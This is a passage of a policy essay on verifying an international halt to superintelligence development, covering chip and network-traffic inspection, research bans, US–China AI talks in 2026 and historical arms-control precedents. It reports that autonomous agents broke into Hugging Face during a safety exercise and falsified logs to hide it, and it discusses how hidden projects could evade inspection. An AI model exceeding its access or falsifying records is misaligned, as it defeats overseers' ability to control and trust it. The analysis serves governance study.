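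Chip production is easier to watch because few factories can make advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things inspectors could check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and serving customers. A power meter can show that a data centre is switched off, but it is less useful for telling training from other heavy computing, so inspectors also want to see the network traffic.

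*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check what AI chips are computing without rerunning everything. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the computations to see whether they get the same results. If inspectors check one computation in 1,000, an operator who runs 1,000 forbidden ones has a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. A large training run would need far more than that, so even light sampling could catch it, provided the devices record all the traffic accurately.

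Rerunning the work can expose customers' data and trade secrets, so the reruns would be done in rooms cut off from outside networks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that it ran an approved program without revealing the contents, may eventually replace these rooms, but they are not yet practical at this scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team of professional attackers who would try to defeat such systems and publish all their results, including failures. Amodo develops verification hardware and would profit from demand for it, but this is the right kind of test. Until someone runs it on a full-size data centre, claims that the equipment is nearly ready deserve some doubt.

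Some uses of AI would be harder to check than others. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, such as weapons with onboard AI. A halt to superintelligence can mostly leave these devices alone, because developers train frontier models in large data centres.

Research ideas are much harder to police than data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. The MIRI draft lets anyone own twice that much without registering, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and the benefit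 of several of the most important ones depends on scale. A hidden group could therefore invent a lot but would struggle to find out which of its inventions mattered. This is better evidence than the bare claim that 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and it suggests that controlling large machines would slow research without stopping it.

Inspectors could also watch people. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. He lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban, including interviews, resident auditors, software that reviews a company's code, and payments to whistleblowers. The American securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. Some of the methods Scher lists are weak or unready. For example, scientists have not shown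 that lie detectors work for screening staff, and code review software might be fooled or miss something new.

Making the research a crime would probably achieve more than any single inspection method, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on governments enforcing the ban. A ban would have little effect on a secret state-run project, because the government would protect its researchers.

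AI systems that do research pose a newer problem. An operator can copy them at will, and small ones run on ordinary computers. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing the training of new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this judgement is out of date. If models now do a large share of AI research, a data centre that only runs existing models could still be producing new AI methods. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training them. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more intrusive and might become impossible. One advantage, according to Scher, is that monitoring machines closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

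### How better methods shrink the target

Scher and colleagues also assume that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year. If it does, a hidden project that needs *N* chips today will need *N*/3ᵗ chips after *t* years to get the same result in the same time. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP at the start and to a project that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Years after the start | Training compute needed | H100-equivalents needed | Chance of finding the project's hardware |
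|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | Probably good |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,111 | Unclear |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 123 | Probably poor |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 14 | Poor, and the owner need not register it |

A fixed threshold can therefore lose most of its value within about four years. If the threefold rate has continued since the summer of 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce what took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then, so much of the margin that Scher and colleagues built into their draft is already gone.

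The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would need to watch a growing number of ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. Sudden advances are another risk. One study they cite found that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less hardware from the start.

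This is the best argument for restricting research, even though a ban would be hard to check. Suppose a ban cuts research effort by 90% and progress slows in proportion. The yearly improvement then falls from a factor of 3 to about 1.12, and the drop from 10,000 chips to 100 takes 42 years instead of about 4. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would work on the most promising ideas first and have AI to help. Even a much less effective ban would give inspectors many more useful years from the same equipment.

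### What leaders could order within weeks

Governments could start a crude halt with the equipment they have. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks, and mention a staged version in which governments declare and centralise all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Operators could then switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would need no new technology to confirm that the machines were off.

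Switching chips off is also the most disruptive option. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, so a general shutdown would take away services that companies, hospitals and governments rely on. Leaders could keep it up for a few weeks in an emergency, but they would soon want some of the chips back on, and inspectors need better tools for that.

Alexander reports that the equipment for Plan A's data centres would take one to two years to get ready. Secure controls inside the chips would take longer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready in months. Companies might then need about four years to produce new chips with these controls. Scher and colleagues think modifying old chips could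 take only one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

These periods are long compared with forecasts of AI progress. Under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028, before secure chips would be ready even on the shorter estimate. If leaders wait for a crisis before paying for this engineering, they will have to choose between a verifiable shutdown and a partial halt that they mostly can't verify. Harack also argues for starting early, because research now would reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises.

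### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that governments would use tracked chips and monitored researchers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that the draft creates this risk, but reply that an unrestricted race is worse because a handful of people could end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. Only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this reply satisfying. Anyone who doubts that it is coming is being asked to accept certain surveillance to prevent a harm that may never happen.

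Others would go further than the draft and destroy the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, whereas with its chips intact it could resume AI development the day it left. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to contain the danger. They gave up some safety to make the agreement more politically appealing, and they acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

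Kokotajlo defends Plan A's choice to leave researchers free to publish, arguing that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter limits if the political will appears. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that if only the two governments saw new methods and a very efficient algorithm were found, both could secretly run it on hidden chips. Publication doesn't solve that problem, but it at least lets everyone know that the agreement has stopped working.

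Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that large data centres and chip factories are relatively easy to observe. He objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests, and that it assumes the rest of the world can be brought in without conflict. He also thinks that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike, but these sites would be valuable and easy to destroy, so a false alarm might tempt either side to seize or attack them first. This is a strong objection to Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, but the rest of the inspection system could work without that arrangement.

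Alexander says the scenario assumes a wise American government but requires other countries to behave believably. He thinks China might agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would be giving up its lead, so its consent is harder to explain.

Scher and colleagues write that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the institute's proposal to wartime alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat, such as the one between Churchill and Stalin. It admits that superintelligence is a less clear and less external danger than an invading army. Leaders today would have to act on a forecast that many experts dispute.

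MIRI proposes building up to the agreement in stages. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and limited disclosures about chips, then tell each other about large training runs in advance and test inspection methods together, and only later accept binding limits. Each step needs less conviction than the full agreement, and the early steps would prepare the inspectors. But a slow approach also gives governments time to build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist on a large scale yet.

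## What national leaders have agreed so far

MIRI's plan begins with joint declarations, and leaders have already issued many. News reports use "agreement" for anything from a promise to meet again to a binding treaty, so it helps to grade every commitment on one scale.

| Grade | What governments promise |
|---|---|
| Talk | To discuss AI, or to go on discussing it |
| Notification | To tell each other about certain events |
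| Stated principle | To uphold a rule about what AI must never do, or what people must always decide |
| Limit on development | To keep AI below a ceiling, such as MIRI's cap on training compute |
| Verified limit | To keep below a ceiling and let others check |

A higher grade of agreement would restrict AI more if everyone complied, but it doesn't always take more work. For example, two presidents can state a principle in one meeting, whereas a notification system needs staff and reporting rules. By early December 2026, leaders had talked, promised notification and stated principles, but no two governments had publicly agreed to limit AI development, with or without verification.

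### Before 2026

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and meet again. At the Seoul summit six months later, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, but have not produced any that bind a developer. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later ended with another voluntary declaration.

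President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to CTEE's *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行*, each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI. The two governments did not meet for a second session before Biden left office.

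After Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* noted that it was unclear whether further talks or measures would follow. The promise required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch missiles. A president could also take only minutes to approve whatever a machine recommended and still claim to be keeping the promise.

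A year later, at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, Xi proposed a global body to govern AI. Regan (2025) reports in *China’s Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* that the leaders adopted an AI initiative there, but that APEC decisions are non-binding and Trump had already flown home.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The May meeting in Beijing mainly led to new bodies for trade and investment. The specific commitments on AI came in September, after incidents over the summer. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA reports that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

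On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI emergencies. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry counts the exchange of views at those talks as the dialogue's first session. The dialogue runs under the existing trade consultations, so the officials who negotiate tariffs are also responsible for talks about losing control of AI.

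Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas at the White House later that week. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the American fact sheet provided for a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed the same commitments in an eight-point consensus.

The two governments' texts differ in wording and in purpose. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Beijing kept "artificial intelligence" in its own text and replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Beijing also treats the dialogue as a route to global governance centred on the United Nations. Trump had rejected any international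 scheme to govern AI at the UN three days before the fact sheet came out. The difference in wording is mostly harmless, but the difference in purpose could matter as soon as anyone proposes a rule for other countries to adopt.

Neither text specifies how the incident channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents count or what each side must disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which reports to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects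 the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's first step is the hard one because a government can only share information it has. Australia took about three months to learn that someone had breached its own Medicare portal. If OpenAI or DeepSeek kept an incident secret for that long, the channel would be useless for its purpose.

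Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The presidents met for an hour on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

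VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. Xi's statement is compatible with the agreement Bessent reported and broader in scope, but it is an appeal to both countries. Only Washington has publicly described the military principle as agreed.

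In the same interview, Bessent also applied the principle first to "any military decisions" and then to major military operations. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the wider rule but arguably not the narrower one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Both countries' armed forces want more of this technology. China's military has sought AI to speed up its decisions, and in September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

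Even a perfect version of this rule would not restrict the development of superintelligence, because a company could train a superintelligent system in a civilian data centre without any army delegating a decision to it.

### The November session

The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed 27 November for it. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place.

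The silence may mean the AI session did not take place, because other talks from the same summits were reported promptly. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry published an account the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Officials may still have met quietly about AI, or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session. But the plans had been fairly ambitious. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared grading of AI risks among the topics. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what should happen if a side fails to report. If officials did meet, they have published nothing on these topics.

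### Everyone else

Other leaders have tried to influence the United States and China. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI. On Monday, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto action against themselves.

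French President Emmanuel Macron says 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed his Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reports. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. That would penalize companies that refuse, which the other declarations don't do. But as with a European ban, a developer could give up those customers and keep training, so the strength of the penalty depends on how many rich countries join.

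The UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November, which Macron addressed by video. Guterres asked member states there to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. According to The Brussels Times, he wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how strongly to promote the framework.

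The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025) reports that when Trump announced the summit, he put the removal of "burdensome regulations" on the agenda, along with cheaper energy and new technologies. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) relays an interview in which he said that Xi would come. It would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year, and tariff cuts and the trade truce that expires in January will leave them less time for AI. They might announce the missing dialogue session or a starting date for the incident channel, but a limit on development would be very surprising.

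| Commitment | Grade | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Talk | Summits have continued, with less American support |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Talk | One session under Biden |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Stated principle | Covers nuclear launch decisions only |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talk | China reports one session; the November round is unconfirmed |
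| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Notification | Promised, with no public starting date or definition of an incident |
| Declaration of 22 countries, September 2026 | Stated principle | Human control of AI |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Talk | Executives asked for common testing standards |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Stated principle | Macron wants market access to depend on it |
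| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Stated principle | Rests on Bessent's spoken account |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Talk | A request to begin discussing a framework |

### What moves leaders and what holds them back

Incidents seem to have influenced leaders most. The incident line came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and Bessent discussed the attack in the interview where he announced the line. He blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to," which left that decision with the companies.

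The same kind of event can also push a government to go faster. In November Bessent cited cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, because he considers those laboratories the best defence. An incident gives Washington a reason to call Beijing if it looks like an accident, but a reason to speed up its own AI development if it looks like an attack.

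Pressure has also come from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to support tools for pacing AI development. The letter matters because the signatories know the technology and would lose income in a slowdown. But they asked for the means to slow down, which a president can grant more easily than a slowdown itself.

In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Politicians can safely ignore that view unless it affects how people vote. Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and the Future of Life Institute claimed the Senate results as a victory for its cause, though that is not evidence that AI decided any seats. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, then called for Congress to pause advanced AI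 development and ban superintelligence, saying this couldn't wait until 2027.

But a Democratic Congress might not welcome a deal with Xi. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also signed a vague "peace declaration" with Xi and Vladimir Putin. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, calling the summit a "historic embarrassment" and accusing Trump of bowing to adversaries. A formal treaty needs two thirds of the Senate's votes. The election may also have drawn Trump's attention elsewhere. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought the two presidents would prefer easy progress on farm trade, which could help Trump in agricultural states.

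Trump's statements on regulation have been inconsistent. *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (The Independent News, 2026) reports that he posted in September that the government "will rein things in if we have to". He also persuaded company leaders to sign the White House Accord. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", then told reporters that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him refusing any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A real limit on development would very likely lower the value of the companies it restrained, so his condition rules out nearly anything stronger than a statement of principle. He has not dropped that condition, even when speaking in favor of safety rules.

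Chinese experts close to the government do not take Xi's emphasis on human control to mean going slower. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong in early December, days after the essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The term "human control" suits both governments partly because each can claim to have it already.

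Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed the bounds of their design or change their own goals. This is similar to Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the same forum that recursive self-improvement had already begun. If the United States and China ever agree to limit development, their first limit might well apply to self-improving systems, because both could present it as keeping control without having to admit to slowing down.

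### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, that better summits won't get governments much further. They call coordination "close to impossible" at present. They think the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its models and training. Countries without frontier companies worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and the companies hold most of the relevant information. A crisis could change this by leaving governments worse off if they did nothing than if they coordinated, and by weakening those who usually block coordination.

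Their cases fit the scale rather well. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led states to strengthen their cyber authorities and helped clarify principles of acceptable conduct. The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 went furthest, producing the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses and supervisors to check that they do. COVID-19 is the cautionary case, because governments improvised and often worked separately. They adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak.

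Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the differences partly to preparation, since bank regulators already had a committee in Basel that had set standards for decades. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on the conditions that would trigger emergency powers, give AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, and build ways to shut models down. Barnett and Scher want their "Off Switch" in place early for much the same reason.

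The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that rivalry had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, yet six months later the United States and China had a dialogue and a promised incident channel. An incident far short of a catastrophe was evidently enough to restart talks, though it did not produce a limit, as they would have predicted. Their claim about China may be too strong, because inspectors can count chips and monitor network traffic without seeing a model's contents.

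A larger difficulty is that governments may respond too slowly. Regulators published the Basel III rules 27 months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and gave banks several more years to comply. If an AI crisis struck in mid-2027 and governments worked just as fast, they would publish rules in the autumn of 2029, well after the date Lifland and colleagues expect for the superhuman AI researcher. Governments were also still in charge after the earlier crises, which nobody can count on after an AI crisis. Waiting for a crisis works only if people survive the first serious one and it frightens them enough to change their minds.

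### Foundation or substitute

The best case for optimism is that Washington and Beijing, which had little in place two years ago, now have named officials responsible for AI talks, a promised incident channel and presidents who meet every few months. For the channel to work, each government would have to learn what goes wrong inside its own laboratories, and the two would have to agree on what counts as dangerous. A limit on development would require the same two things. Talks can also build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. In a somewhat encouraging Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after agreeing on their hotline in June 1963, though lingering fear from the Cuban missile crisis probably did more for the treaty than the hotline did. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest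 agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation.

Pessimists can answer that leaders have chosen commitments that don't slow the race. Bessent said that the military principle has "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that America must stay ahead. An incident channel carries warnings after an accident has happened, which may be too late if a model has already escaped. The presidents' shared principle took two years to expand from nuclear launches to major military actions. At that pace, it would reach model training long after most forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers. Summits also let leaders look responsible to worried voters, which reduces the pressure to do anything harder. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

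The pessimists have the stronger case on the declarations, because nobody has defined their terms, monitored compliance or set a penalty for breaking them. The incident channel is different because it would require both governments to build something, and it would be useful even if neither wanted to slow down. But the Geneva talks stopped after one session, and only one session of the new dialogue has been confirmed by either government. The channel also remains a promise until Washington or Beijing uses it to report an incident that the other hasn't already read about in the news.

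## Earlier attempts by states to stop or speed up a technology

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy. His promise was about as firm as those Trump and Xi made in 2026, and within a year the resulting talks had failed. Governments have done better in other cases. They have stopped testing nuclear bombs in the air and almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy ozone, and they have spent heavily to get a bomb, a Moon landing and a vaccine sooner. These cases help to show when leaders can change a technology's course, but they are less useful for estimating how many years leaders can delay it or bring it forward.

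### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American proposal for controlling the atomic bomb from its drafting to its defeat. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, and wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

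President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch made the plan harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, possibly by atomic attack, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Every state would destroy its bombs within three months, though only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each state would punish its own violators.

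Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto, so the plan never took effect. Both proposals would have exposed whichever side moved first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have saved the plan, since Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and many American officials supported control only on terms that required them to give up little. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if the two countries had been equally strong.

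American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed the Soviets lacked good uranium, and one war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later the CIA, which didn't yet know about the test, gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

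Soviet espionage explains part of that error. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen American secrets, so spying saved them about two years, give or take one. Leaders who think a rival is far behind have little reason to bargain. American officials can test released Chinese AI models themselves, so they are less likely to misjudge the gap by four years, although an unreleased model could still surprise them.

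### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had more success with a narrower aim. In November 1958 they stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes the halt as informal. Each side used its own seismometers and air samples to monitor the others. France had not joined, and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

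The negotiators could not agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also attributes the Soviet reluctance to the risk that inspectors would discover Moscow had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. A government can therefore refuse inspection to hide weakness as well as to cheat. China might similarly worry about revealing how few advanced chips it has.

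The nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, with a series it must have been preparing for some time, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the Arms Control Association's count, the two countries conducted no tests in 1959 or 1960, then 69 in 1961 and 175 in 1962. That averages 61 a year over the four years, compared with 48 in 1957. In number of tests, they had more than made up for the pause by the end of 1962, which makes it a clear example of an overhang.

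In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finally agreed on a lasting nuclear test ban by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't verify. The treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space (Nuclear Museum, *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016). Fallout drifts across borders, so the ban could be checked without inspectors. The treaty has held for more than 60 years and made the air much cleaner, but the signatories kept developing their weapons through underground tests. Kennedy had believed that a test ban would prevent other countries from getting the bomb, but China tested one 14 months after the signing.

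Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear powers kept their weapons, the other members promised not to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sent inspectors to check that fuel from civilian reactors didn't go into bombs. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Nobody has a sound estimate of how much of that difference the treaty made, because American alliances and threats also persuaded several governments to give up their programmes.

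*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Soviet leaders had seen the earlier Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in an American advantage. An AI treaty signed now would also lock in an American lead, though a much smaller one.

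Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often cite the record on nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to 80 years without a large-scale nuclear war and treats the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement. These examples are fair evidence that strong states can often keep a technology from weaker ones. However, a halt to superintelligence would first have to bind the states leading in AI, and the superpowers never denied themselves nuclear weapons. By 1986 they had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

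States can also leave treaties easily. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed arms and environmental agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty; they mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. Governments that wanted to halt AI only until they could build it safely would have no precedent for deciding when that point had come.

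### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of other states signed a convention against developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention almost immediately. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, before the convention came into force in 1975, and the whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the deception lasted until President Yeltsin admitted to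 the programme in 1992.

The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to judge because there is no good forecast from 1972 to compare the outcome with. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The convention made his decision harder to reverse, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme for nearly two decades. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it thought inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

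### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements, the Montreal Protocol, limited a profitable product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 tightened this to a complete phase-out, which rich countries reached in 1996. A fund helped poorer countries pay for new equipment. Members could not trade in CFCs with states that stayed out, and every UN member has since joined.

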